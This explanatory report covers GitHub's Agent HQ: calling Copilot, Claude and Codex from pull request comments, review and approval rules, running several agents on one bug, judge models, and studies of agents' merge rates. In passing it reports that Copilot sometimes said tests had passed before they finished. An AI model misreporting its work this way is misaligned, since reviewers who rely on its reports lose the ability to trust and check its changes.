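After Claude opens a draft pull request for the postcode bug, the developer can ask for changes by mentioning @claude in a comment. She can also mention @codex or @copilot on the same page. At launch, GitHub told customers that agents' changes would be "reviewed the same way you'd review a teammate's work." The pull request pages do work that way, with some important exceptions, but it is more doubtful that people read an agent's code as they would a colleague's.

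### Calling an agent in a comment

GitHub explains mentions in most detail for @copilot. A developer types the name in a comment, followed by a request, such as "@copilot Fix the failing tests". An eyes emoji appears on the comment, and the pull request's timeline shows that Copilot has started work. According to GitHub, Copilot responds only if the developer has write access (permission to change the repository's files) and the pull request is open.

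Copilot could previously treat an ordinary comment as a command. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), GitHub responded to user feedback in August 2025 by making Copilot act only when someone with write access mentions it. Reviewers can now discuss its code without triggering it. The rule also prevents strangers from directing the agent in public repositories.

Each mention starts a new session, but Copilot keeps context from its previous session on the same pull request, according to GitHub's review guide. GitHub also recommends submitting review comments in a batch, so Copilot has all of them before it starts making changes. Copilot normally uses the model that created the pull request. Since March 2026, developers have been able to choose another from a menu in the comment box, although GitHub's *Pick a model for @copilot in pull request comments* (2026) limited this to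 general comments on github.com, excluding comments on particular lines.

Since March 2026, Copilot has pushed its changes to the existing pull request's branch unless the developer asks for a separate pull request (GitHub, *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026). In October 2025, it instead opened a second pull request on top of the first, so the developer's branch stayed the same until she merged Copilot's changes (GitHub, 2025). The new default is quicker, but the branch may change while she is working on it, so she should download Copilot's commits before continuing. When GitHub introduced this default, Copilot couldn't push to pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors often work.

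GitHub says developers can mention @claude or @codex in an existing pull request to ask for changes. The write-access rule presumably applies to both agents, since they share Copilot's limitations. GitHub's instructions don't specify whether Claude and Codex push to the existing branch or open a new pull request when mentioned in another author's pull request. Developers who have a preference can state it in the comment and check where the first commits land.

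A comment can also start Copilot without naming it. In August, GitHub (2026) let teams choose a phrase that triggers an automation when it appears in a comment. The automation could, for example, read a pull request and create issues for the remaining cleanup work. The phrase should be one that nobody will type by accident.

### Passing a pull request to another agent

One of GitHub's suggestions at launch was to have a second agent hunt for edge cases, the unusual inputs that a programmer is likely to forget. This takes one comment. Suppose Claude's fix now accepts "SW1A 1AA" as well as "SW1A1AA", and the developer writes this on Claude's pull request:

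> @codex Look for valid UK postcodes that this change still rejects, and invalid ones that it now accepts. Run the check on each example and reply with the results. Don't change any files.

In this invented exchange, Codex replies that the check still rejects "sw1a 1aa" because it is lowercase, and that it accepts a postcode with five spaces in the middle. The developer doesn't mind the extra spaces, but she knows that customers often type in lowercase, so she asks @claude to accept lowercase postcodes and add Codex's first example to the tests. Claude starts another session and commits the change.

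She told Codex to leave the files alone because GitHub presents mentions mainly as a way to request changes, and Codex might otherwise have started repairing Claude's code. She also passed the result to Claude herself, since one agent may not be able to call another. GitHub says Copilot responds only to people with write access. It is sensible to wait for Codex to finish before calling Claude, in case both push to the same branch.

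Asking Codex to take over the whole fix is harder because Codex probably can't read Claude's session log, so the developer has to write down what Claude tried and why she stopped it.

In February, GitHub let developers choose another agent from a pull request's Assignees menu, but that option may be gone. Assignment can still matter for Copilot. If Copilot doesn't respond to a mention, someone may have unassigned it from the pull request, according to GitHub's troubleshooting advice. A developer who has replaced Copilot with Claude may need to reassign Copilot to use it again.

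### When one name calls two services

Anthropic and OpenAI have their own GitHub integrations, which teams install separately from Agent HQ. They use the same names.

Anthropic offers a GitHub Action that runs Claude Code when someone writes @claude in an issue or pull request. A team installs Anthropic's app and usually supplies an Anthropic API key, so model use is billed separately from Copilot. Anthropic also sells a managed review service to business customers. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a comment that begins "@claude review" starts several agents on the pull request, and the review takes 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, "@codex review" produces a review that covers only serious problems, while @codex followed by anything else starts a task on OpenAI's servers that may push a fix to the branch.

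| Comment | What it calls in Agent HQ | What it calls in the companies' own integrations |
|---|---|---|
| @copilot fix the tests | Copilot cloud agent | Nothing |
| @claude fix the tests | Hosted Claude agent | Anthropic's GitHub Action |
| @claude review | Hosted Claude agent | Anthropic's GitHub Action and its managed review |
| @codex fix the tests | Hosted Codex agent | A Codex task on OpenAI's servers |
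| @codex review | Hosted Codex agent | OpenAI's code review |

None of these instructions covers a repository that has both kinds of integration. Each service watches for comments independently, so both would most likely respond. "@claude fix the tests" could then produce two sessions, two charges and two sets of commits, possibly on one branch. An accidental double response to "@claude review" would cost more, because a developer who wanted a quick opinion from the hosted agent could also be charged for a full review. Until July 2026, that comment also triggered another review after every later push to the pull request.

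Teams can avoid the clash with Anthropic's Action by changing the phrase that triggers it. The *Claude Code Review* workflow in OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for internet routers, responds to "/claude", and only when an owner, member or collaborator writes it. OpenWrt doesn't say why it uses a different phrase, but the same setting would leave @claude free for Agent HQ. OpenAI's instructions don't include such a setting, so a team may have to choose one Codex integration per repository. It is worth testing both names first by mentioning each agent once on an unimportant pull request and seeing which apps respond.

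### From draft to merge

Claude's postcode fix starts as a draft. Before a person reads it, the team may want an automatic first review from Copilot.

GitHub said at launch that Copilot's own agent reviews its code during the session and fixes some of the problems before a developer sees them. GitHub didn't describe the same step for Claude or Codex, but a team can turn on a repository rule that automatically requests a Copilot review of those agents' pull requests.

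That rule worked poorly for agents at first. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update from late August, Copilot didn't automatically review bots' pull requests because there was no licensed person to charge, and it gave pull requests from its own agent only a limited review. Copilot's agent now gets the full review, and other bots can get it at companies that turn on a policy to pay for it directly. Claude and Codex open pull requests through GitHub Apps, so they probably count as bots. If so, they were in Agent HQ for more than six months before their work could get this review automatically.

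Copilot's reviews have become more thorough. At the "Balanced" effort level, three models now review the change and another combines their findings, according to GitHub's November update, also titled *Copilot code review* (2026). Copilot can run commands to test what it suspects. When the author pushes a fix, Copilot closes the comments it considers addressed and leaves the others open, as GitHub announced in September. This saves some clicking, but it also lets Copilot decide whether Claude has resolved Copilot's objections, so a person should check any serious comment that Copilot closes. Teams should also check the rule's bypass list, because Copilot doesn't automatically review pull requests from accounts on it.

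The project's ordinary tests may not have run by this stage. By default, GitHub Actions workflows don't start when Copilot pushes a change. Someone has to inspect the change and click "Approve and run workflows", because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets that a bad change could expose. Copilot can run tests on its own temporary machine, but until someone clicks the button, seeing no failed tests on the pull request page is little evidence that the change works. Administrators can remove the approval requirement.

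Then the human reviewers read the change, comment on it, and either approve it or ask for more work. A person also has to mark the draft pull request as ready and merge it, because Copilot's coding agent can't do either.

### Where an agent differs from a colleague

In GitHub's October 2025 announcement, Anthropic's Krieger said Claude would work alongside a team "like any other collaborator." That is a fair description of much of the process above, since reviewers see and comment on the changed lines as usual, and the repository's required checks still apply.

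Approvals work differently for Copilot's changes. Suppose the shop requires one approval before a merge. If a colleague fixed the postcode bug, the developer could approve his change and he could merge it. If she asked Copilot to fix it, her approval wouldn't count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells her to find another reviewer. In effect, GitHub treats her as a co-author. This is a good rule, because otherwise she could get any code she liked into the shop by having an agent write it and approving it herself. But it is awkward for small teams. With two programmers, each has to review everything the other delegates, and someone working alone can't satisfy the requirement.

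GitHub wrote this rule for Copilot. It should also apply to Claude and Codex, but a company that depends on it ought to test it with each agent. On September 1, GitHub announced that Copilot code review could approve pull requests. If a repository counts those approvals, Copilot could be the required second reviewer for code written by Claude or by Copilot itself. Teams that want the second reviewer to be a person should check whether their settings count Copilot's approvals.

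Responsibility is harder to settle. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* argues that attribution is clear because every commit names the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. But she may not have understood the code. If the postcode fix turns out a month later to break the delivery labels, a human author could explain his reasoning, but Copilot won't respond to a mention on a merged pull request. The developer and her reviewer will have to answer for the change, so they need to understand it before they merge it.

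### Do people review agents' code like a teammate's?

The best large-scale evidence is from before Agent HQ offered Claude and Codex. AIDev is a public dataset of 930,292 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, created by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests created between December 24, 2024 and July 30, 2025, in 2,807 public repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars.

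In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) used this part of AIDev to study what happens to agents' pull requests after they are opened. Only 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. Of the pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that had received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

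These figures cast doubt on GitHub's statement, but they don't show that nobody read the code. In AIDev, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code opened pull requests from the account of the developer who had started them. That developer could have read the change carefully in another program, then opened the pull request and merged it a minute later, and the data would show no review. But some of the commenting accounts were bots, so 39.7% may overstate how often a second person looked. Even if the developer did read the code, merging a pull request in six minutes gives most colleagues no chance to object.

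People merge their own work quickly too, so Russo compared the agents with humans. He collected up to 200 human pull requests per repository, from the same repositories and months as the agents' pull requests, and excluded known bots and agents. He found that 9.6% of the agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones. This is the most direct test of GitHub's statement. Such merges were a small minority in both groups, but about three times as common for agents.

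Russo's main question was how much depends on the repository that receives the work. He measured resolution latency, the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it, and split its variation into two parts. In his example, one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another after 20, 40 and 80. The waits within each repository differ by a factor of four, but the typical waits of the two repositories differ by a factor of twenty, so most of the variation is between them. The statistic he used, the intraclass correlation, is:

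share between repositories = variance between repositories ÷ (variance between repositories + variance within repositories)

He calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very long waits from dominating the result. Among 392 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests each, differences between repositories accounted for 50% of the variation before any adjustment. They accounted for 39% after he adjusted for the size and type of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age. The adjusted estimate is fairly rough, with a 95% interval of 24% to 52%, and leaving out one unusual repository lowers it to 31%.

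Repositories also differ in how they handle people, but less so:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Share between repositories | 0.30 | 0.17 |

These figures cover 280 repositories with enough pull requests of both kinds. The agents' share is 0.30 here instead of 0.39 because Russo used a different sample and fewer adjustments. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits run to several hours, a fairly slow repository (one standard deviation slower than average) took about 2.8 times as long as usual on an agent's pull request and about 2.2 times as long on a human's. Russo didn't compare average waits, so this doesn't mean agents waited longer overall. Repositories also varied more in how often they rejected or requested changes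 to agents' work than to humans' work, but there was no clear difference in how much they varied in the number of comments or rounds of review.

It is unclear why they differ more. Adjusting for the role of the person who started or wrote each pull request explained little of the variation, even though repository owners and members started 43.8% of the agents' pull requests and wrote only 27.8% of the human ones, so many agent users are probably merging their own work. Some of the gap may arise before review, because the size of pull requests shows a similar pattern. Written rules could also matter, but only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions while agents were submitting work there, too few to test. More than half had a file, such as AGENTS.md, telling agents how to write code, but many of these projects didn't tell people how to review it.

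Whether an agent's pull request drew any response depended especially on the repository. The same agent's pull requests are therefore probably "reviewed like a teammate's" in some projects but not in others. This also makes it risky to compare agents using pooled data. Of Russo's 392 repositories, 285 had work from only one of the five agents, so an agent with a high merge rate may have worked in projects that accept pull requests more readily.

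His results may not carry over to private company repositories or to newer agents. More recent figures come from Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview index of agents' public activity on GitHub. In a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, in repositories that belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars, 45.5% had a human reviewer. The rate was 79.5% for Copilot, 44.4% for Claude Code and 32% for Codex. These rates come from small samples of at most 120 pull requests per agent, and Amplifying doesn't separate work done through Agent HQ.

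Some of that difference could come from whose account opens the pull request. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer who submits Claude Code's work under her own name can't approve it. In Agent HQ, Claude's app opens the pull request, so she can review it. Agent HQ could therefore raise the recorded review rate even if developers read the code no more carefully than before.

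## How can developers compare agents on the same task?

A developer can give one issue to Claude, Codex and Copilot and keep the fix she likes best. This is a reasonable way to fix a bug, but it doesn't reliably show which agent is better, because luck has a large effect on results from only a few tasks.

### One issue, three pull requests

Suppose the developer assigns the postcode bug to all three agents, and their three sessions produce these draft pull requests:

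| | Claude | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Ignores spaces and capitals when checking | Allows one space in the usual place | Deletes the space before checking and saving |
| Lines changed, without tests | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| New tests | With and without a space, lowercase | With and without a space | With and without a space |
| Stored address | Unchanged | Unchanged | Loses its space |

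All three drafts fix the reported bug and pass their own tests, so she has to look further.

She can run each agent's new tests on the other two drafts. Claude's lowercase test fails on both. The issue didn't mention lowercase, so Codex and Copilot did what she asked there, but now she knows about another input that customers will probably type. She should also run the project's full tests on every draft, including any whose workflows are awaiting approval, rather than rely on the agents' own reports. Create IT, a software company that tried GitHub's hosted Copilot and Claude agents, found that Copilot sometimes reported that tests had passed before they finished.

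A small change is quicker to read and usually easier to undo. Line counts can mislead, though, because they include helpful comments as well as needless functions. Codex's draft is the shortest here, but Claude's extra lines handle another case.

Side effects are harder to spot. Copilot's draft changes the address that the shop stores, against the instructions in the issue, and the tests pass because none of them checks stored addresses. In a similar real case at Create IT, a Copilot session avoided a database error by making the program process items one at a time instead of all at once, but the reviewer didn't want to give up the speed.

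Developers can also compare how easily the next programmer could understand and change each agent's code. Create IT asked the hosted Claude agent to fix a simple bug in a text-handling function, and the agent wrote a loop with extra logic for the special cases. The reviewer thought the code was correct but wanted something simpler, a disagreement that tests can't settle.

In the invented example, the developer picks Codex's draft, pastes Claude's lowercase test into a comment and asks @codex to make it pass. Once another programmer has approved the result, she merges it and closes the other two drafts. Merging one doesn't close the others, and a colleague could waste time reviewing any left open. She gives a reason for closing each one, such as "Changes the stored address", because agents that work on the checkout later may read it.

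Reading every agent's draft takes time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso et al., 2026) cites a report by the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and a 91% increase in review time. The report covered ordinary AI use, where each pull request could be useful by itself, whereas a team that runs three agents on one issue reads three drafts and normally merges one. Running several agents makes most sense when the fix is short to read or a mistake would have serious consequences.

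### How much do three attempts help?

Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, and the three succeed or fail independently of one another. All three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

If three agents each produce a correct draft 60% of the time and fail independently, at least one draft is right 93.6% of the time. But the agents may tend to fail on the same tasks, which would lower that figure, and the developer still has to recognize the right draft.

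Agents can fail for the same reason. Say 20% of issues leave out something essential, so all three agents get those wrong, and each agent fixes 75% of the rest. Each one still fixes 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of issues overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now:

0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) = 0.7875

Shared blind spots lower the chance that at least one agent succeeds from 93.6% to about 79%, even though each agent's own success rate is unchanged. If all three always succeeded and failed together, the chance would be 60%, the same as with a single session.

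Angular Architects' *Loop Engineering with Super Mario and Twelve AI Coding Agents* describes a trial in which the agents made many of the same mistakes. In July 2026, the consulting firm gave twelve agents the same two tickets for a small Super Mario clone. One asked for a Koopa Troopa, an enemy that hides in its shell when Mario jumps on it, and the other asked for Mario to bounce off the enemies he lands on. Each agent started from a fresh copy of the code and ran in its maker's own tool, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, not in Agent HQ. An automated loop had each agent plan, write, review and merge its work. A person then read the code, ran the tests and played the game, and agents whose code had bugs that needed fixing got one more run.

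All twelve agents eventually produced a working Koopa, four of them on the first attempt. But eleven chose the wrong pictures for it from the game's image file, including one that used a fish. Nearly every agent that needed another run had also made the Koopa face left while it moved right, which no test caught. The ticket included an instruction to imitate an existing enemy, which looks the same from both sides, but not which way the Koopa should face. By contrast, the other ticket included an explicit rule that holding down the jump key must never cause repeated jumps, and eleven of the twelve agents implemented it correctly.

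Only Claude Fable 5 chose the right pictures, so a team that picked three of the twelve agents at random would have had a one in four chance of including it. The trial covered one small game, with one run per agent before the fixes, and several agents used models from the same company. Still, adding a sentence to the ticket about which way the Koopa faces would probably have helped more than running a second or third agent.

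The other difficulty is recognizing the right draft. If three agents work independently and each succeeds 60% of the time, exactly one draft is right in 28.8% of cases (3 × 0.6 × 0.4²), and the developer has to pick it over two wrong ones. If she picks at random, she gets a correct fix 60% of the time, the same as with one agent. At least two drafts are right 64.8% of the time, so if wrong drafts tend to share a mistake, following the majority gains her less than five percentage points. Most of the benefit of three attempts therefore depends on good tests and careful reading.

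### Giving each agent a different job

The agents don't all have to write a fix. When GitHub launched the February preview, it suggested three roles for them, which would work like this on the postcode bug:

- **Architecture:** One or more agents look at how the parts of a program depend on one another and whether a change could upset something elsewhere. An agent might notice that the server checks postcodes again under the old rule, so the order would fail after the customer leaves the checkout page.
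- **Edge cases:** Another agent looks for unusual inputs, timing problems and assumptions that break under heavy use. The earlier @codex comment about other postcodes is a request of this kind.
- **Smallest safe change:** A separate agent proposes the smallest change that existing code and data can still work with. Here that might be Codex's three lines.

A developer can ask for the architecture check and the smallest change before anyone edits a file, then ask for edge cases once there is a draft to review. The advice may conflict. An agent reviewing the architecture could reasonably recommend moving both postcode checks into one shared file, while an agent asked for the smallest change would leave them where they are. With customers unable to pay, the developer would probably merge the small repair to both checks now and open an issue for the cleanup.

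GitHub didn't match the roles to particular agents, and it gave no evidence that three companies' agents do this better than one agent asked three times. Mixing agents could help if models from different companies miss different things. GitHub relied on the same idea in August, when it added a second opinion from a "complementary model" to VS Code to catch missed details and edge cases. The Koopa trial is a reason for some caution, because agents from several companies overlooked the same things. A specific question, such as "Does anything else check postcodes?", may matter more than which agent answers it.

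### The comparison preview in VS Code

In May, GitHub (2026) let VS Code users open several agent sessions next to each other, but they still had to start each session and compare the results by hand. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.143*, the release notes for an October version of the editor, introduced a preview that does most of this for them. The full notes, which Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints, describe the process:

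1. In the Agents window, the developer selects "Compare Models" from the model menu.
2. She chooses two or more models. She can mix the Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses and set different reasoning levels, which control how much a model thinks before it answers.
3. She writes one prompt and starts all the attempts together. Each runs in its own session, and she can look at its changes at any time.
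4. If she wants, she picks a judge model, which evaluates the attempts and recommends one. Its scorecard lists the time and tokens each attempt used, with the judge's reasons, evidence from any checks, and links to the attempts.
5. She can then click "Synthesize" to have a model improve the recommended attempt with ideas from the others. This step never starts by itself.

In the next version, released on October 28, Microsoft turned the feature on by default for eligible new sessions and nicknamed it "Agent Bake-Off". It now works in projects that exist only on the developer's computer. It also works in a chat with no project, but without a judge or synthesis. It doesn't work in Dev Containers, which are ready-made environments for running a project.

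The developer gets separate worktrees instead of the draft pull requests she would get by assigning an issue on github.com. According to Microsoft's *Use the Agents window*, a new worktree contains only committed files. If she has just written a failing postcode test but hasn't committed it, none of the attempts will include it. Worktrees also leave out files that Git ignores, often including installed libraries, so an agent may be unable to run the tests until someone sets up the project in its worktree.

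Developers at companies that centrally manage Copilot's settings can presumably compare models only within Copilot's harness.

Synthesis could help when each attempt has a different strength. For the postcode bug, it could combine Codex's short fix with Claude's lowercase test. But it could also include the Copilot code that deletes the space, and the combined code is new, so it wasn't tested in any of the original attempts. Microsoft recommends rerunning the relevant checks after combining changes from several sessions, which is good advice here too.

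In November, Microsoft added an optional setting that lets developers mix harnesses within one session. For example, a developer can have Claude review a plan that Copilot wrote and keep both conversations together. This is more like GitHub's review roles than a comparison of agents on the same task.

### What can a judge model add?

A judge model can read three long drafts in the time a person needs to read part of one. It can flag that only Claude tested lowercase postcodes, or that Copilot's draft affects stored addresses. The developer can check these claims quickly, so they are probably more useful to her than the judge's overall recommendation.

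The recommendation still has to be better than a random choice to improve on using one agent. If three agents each independently have a 60% chance of producing a correct draft, at least one draft is correct 93.6% of the time. In those cases, a random choice picks a correct draft 64% of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.936). A judge that picked one 80% of the time would raise the developer's overall success rate from 60% to about 75%. Microsoft's release notes don't include a figure for how often its judge picks the best attempt.

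A judge can also miss differences that matter to a reviewer. In September 2026, Gradle, which makes a widely used tool for building software, gave two agents the same small bug to fix. Some pages of Gradle's documentation linked to the manual for Java 21 instead of Java 17. Both agents got the same prompt, code version, and limits of 50 turns, 5 million tokens and 45 minutes. Gradle ran each agent once, in its maker's own command-line tool, not in Agent HQ.

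| | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model's verdict | Pass | Pass |
| Time | 14 min 21 s | 12 min 3 s |
| Cost | $4.34 | $3.54 |
| Tokens | 1.54 million | 2.40 million |
| Lines added for the fix | 13 | 3 |
| Wrote a test to stop the bug returning | Yes | No |

Gradle's reviewer clearly preferred Claude's fix, even though it was longer, slower and more expensive. It came with a test and a comment explaining why the new setting was needed. It also applied only to the two existing parts of the documentation, whereas Codex's three lines would silently affect any part added later. Gradle decided to turn Claude's version into a real pull request.

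The judge followed its instructions when it passed both fixes. Gradle had told it to pass a fix that was in the right place, corrected the links and compiled, and both did. It would probably have rated them differently if its instructions had asked for a test. The reviewer's preference isn't conclusive, since the reviewer knew which agent had written which fix and might have felt differently after another run.

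Angular Architects hid the agents' names from its judge. The judge rated the structure of each agent's code from 1 to 5 on two measures, and when the firm repeated the whole evaluation, every score was within one point of the original. The scores were fairly consistent, though one point is a lot on a five-point scale when several attempts are close. Consistent scores are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same error.

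The firm then gave its weakest agent explicit rules about code structure. The agent's structure scores rose from 2 to 4 on both measures, but it wrote ten tests instead of twelve, and test coverage of the new code fell from 38% to 31%. A developer who looked only at the structure scores would have missed the decline in testing. They would also have missed the backward-walking Koopa, because nobody had asked the judge to look at the game.

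For the postcode bug, the developer should therefore write her criteria into the prompt, including the rule about stored addresses and the tests she expects. If she doesn't mention the delivery labels, a judge may be no more likely than the agents to consider them. A judge could also favor code from its own company's model or the attempt it reads first. Microsoft's notes don't mention hiding the models' names or varying the order. She can guard against both biases by asking a judge from another company and checking whether the recommendation changes.

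### Finding out which agent is better

A fair comparison matters if the developer wants to decide which agent to use next month, but not if she only wants the postcode bug fixed.

For a fair comparison, the agents need the same issue text, starting commit, instructions, installed software, internet access and time limit. The developer should select the models rather than use "Auto", and either judge the first drafts or allow every agent the same number of follow-up comments. Otherwise, one agent may do better because it received more help.

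Even then, she is comparing whole products. In Gradle's trial, Claude Code had a tool for fetching web pages, and Claude used it to read the source code of the program that generates the documentation. Codex did everything through a single command tool and never went online. To compare harnesses alone, she would have to run the same Anthropic model in Copilot's harness and in Anthropic's, while running several models in Copilot's harness would compare only the models.

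*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a larger test of that kind, run outside Agent HQ but with the SDKs on which GitHub's hosted Claude and Codex agents are built. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that isn't tied to one model maker. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, so even 80 tasks left a lot of uncertainty.

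GitHub reached a similar result when it tested its own Copilot harness against Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models. Completion rates were about equal, and Copilot used fewer tokens in most configurations. GitHub has an obvious interest in these results, but its finding on completion rates agrees with Arjmandi's.

The averages may hide differences between kinds of task. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower than deepagents on 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so someone needs to repeat the test before anyone relies on this difference. Time limits can also distort a comparison. Of 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a working fix. If a hosted session runs out of time, developers should check any commits it pushed before counting it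 as a failure.

A few comparisons can easily mislead. Suppose she gives five bugs to Claude and Codex and prefers the same agent's fix four times or more. That feels decisive. But if the agents are equally good, each comparison is like a coin toss, and there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of winners. Claude wins exactly four times in 5 of them and all five in 1, and the same goes for Codex:

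2 × (5 + 1) ÷ 32 = 0.375

If two agents are equally good, one of them still wins at least four of five comparisons 37.5% of the time. With three equal agents, one wins at least three of five 63% of the time, so developers can easily pick a favorite that is no better than the others. A better agent can also lose. If Claude's fix is better in 60% of cases, Codex still wins most of the five comparisons 32% of the time. More tasks make misleading results less likely, but slowly. Over ten comparisons, one of two equal agents wins at least eight about 11% of the time.

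Leading models can be much closer than that. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models in 5 harnesses on 100 everyday tasks that were not repository work. The top three models scored within 1.1 percentage points of one another, from 61.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A team would need roughly 30,000 independent attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small with the usual statistical test. Running that many attempts on a team's own bugs is neither practical nor worthwhile. When two agents are that close, speed, price and how pleasant their code is to review are better reasons to choose one.

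Create IT is the only one of the three companies with hands-on trials here that used GitHub's hosted agents. It gave them work from its own list in August 2025, March 2026 and some months in between, with these approximate results:

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 130 | 30 | 23% |
| Claude | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Human developers | 400 | 390 | 98% |

These results don't show that Copilot beat Claude, because the agents mostly had different tasks. Even if each of Claude's five pull requests had the same 23% chance of being merged as Copilot's, there would be a 27% chance that none were merged (0.77⁵). Create IT didn't try Codex. The gap between agents and people is also hard to interpret, because many of the Copilot pull requests were explorations that the team never expected to merge.

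Create IT assigned the same issue to Copilot and Claude at least once. Copilot failed with an error before it could start, while Claude got to work. When the team tried Copilot again some days later, it opened a pull request and then failed with another error. About 30 of Create IT's GitHub Actions runs failed across its 130 Copilot pull requests, so sometimes a second agent is useful simply because it can run when the first one fails.

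## What do larger studies show about which agent does better?

Three studies from 2026 compared thousands of pull requests written by agents, and their results differ on which agent does best. Among the three agents in Agent HQ, Codex usually had the highest acceptance rate (the share of its pull requests that people merge) and Copilot always had the lowest. Claude came first in the one analysis that adjusted for how readily each repository merges pull requests. When researchers give agents identical tasks, the differences between them are mostly a few percentage points.

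All of this evidence comes from outside Agent HQ. The pull requests date from 2025, before GitHub hosted Claude and Codex, and the controlled tests used command-line programs or the companies' SDKs.

### Three studies of acceptance rates

All three studies start from AIDev, the dataset Russo also used, so they are not fully independent of one another.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests from five agents. All were closed, came from repositories with permissive licenses, and had at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. Teams merged 77.9% of Codex's pull requests, 71.9% of Claude Code's and 68.0% of Copilot's. The order was the same in the 11 weeks when all five agents were active.

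The type of task mattered about as much as the agent. Teams accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Codex had the highest acceptance rate for bug fixes (83.0%), Claude Code for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), and the coding agent Cursor for tests (77.8%).

Pinna and colleagues then compared the agents in pairs within each type of task, which took 64 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of those would look significant even if all the agents were equal, so the researchers divided the threshold by 64. Six differences were still significant. Only one was between two agents that are now in Agent HQ, with Codex doing better than Copilot on bug fixes. No comparison involving Claude met the stricter threshold.

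In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) used nearly all of the 33,596 pull requests in the most detailed part of AIDev, reviewed or not. They calculated the share of each agent's pull requests that were merged for each type of task, then averaged those shares across task types. Codex averaged 0.83, Claude 0.66 and Copilot 0.45.

That average gives every type of task the same weight, however rare. Claude's 0.88 for build changes comes from eight pull requests, and its 0.67 for performance improvements comes from three. If we weight the types by their number of pull requests instead, Claude's rate falls to about 0.59, Codex's stays at 0.83, and Copilot's drops slightly to 0.43.

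In July, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, reported a different order. They studied Python repositories with more than 100 stars and collected closed pull requests up to November 20, 2025. Their comparison of agents covers 9,227 agent pull requests in 309 repositories. Before any adjustment, Codex was first again, with 90.7% merged against 79.1% for Claude and 70.3% for Copilot. They then fitted a model that separates the agent from the repository:

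log-odds of merging = baseline + agent + time period + repository

The odds of merging are the chance that a team merges a pull request divided by the chance that it doesn't. The repository term is higher for projects that merge pull requests more readily, so an agent gets less credit for a merge in those projects. For a repository of average selectivity, the model's estimated chance of merging is 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 59.6% for Copilot.

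Claude's odds are therefore 0.843 ÷ 0.157, or about 5.4, and Copilot's are 0.596 ÷ 0.404, or about 1.5. The ratio between these odds is 3.6, but teams merged Claude's work only 1.4 times as often as Copilot's (84.3% against 59.6%). The odds ratio is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 7. Claude's lead over Codex could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

| | Reviewed, closed pull requests | All submitted pull requests | Python repositories, raw | Python repositories, adjusted |
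|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.9% | 83% | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude | 71.9% | 66% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 68.0% | 45% | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Number of Claude pull requests | 139 | 459 | 191 | 191 |

### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which pull requests the researchers counted. Pinna and colleagues filtered out 91% of Codex's pull requests but only 56% of Copilot's. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments and that teams merged most of those. Leaving out pull requests without comments probably lowers Codex's merge rate.

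The filters have the opposite effect on Copilot, whose merge rate is 68% with them and about 45% without. Part of the reason may be drafts that were still open when data collection ended. Rahman and colleagues counted open pull requests as submitted but not merged, while Pinna and colleagues left them out. The Copilot data in this part of AIDev covers only mid-May to July 2025, so people may not have decided on many of the drafts yet.

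The order changes in the Python study because of differences between repositories. Codex's raw merge rate was 90.7%, compared with about 85% for people's own pull requests. This is probably because many of Codex's pull requests went to projects that merge nearly everything, often because the developer who started the agent also did the merging, though Codex may instead have written better code than the projects' human contributors. When the model accounts for the differences between repositories, Codex's estimate drops by 17 points.

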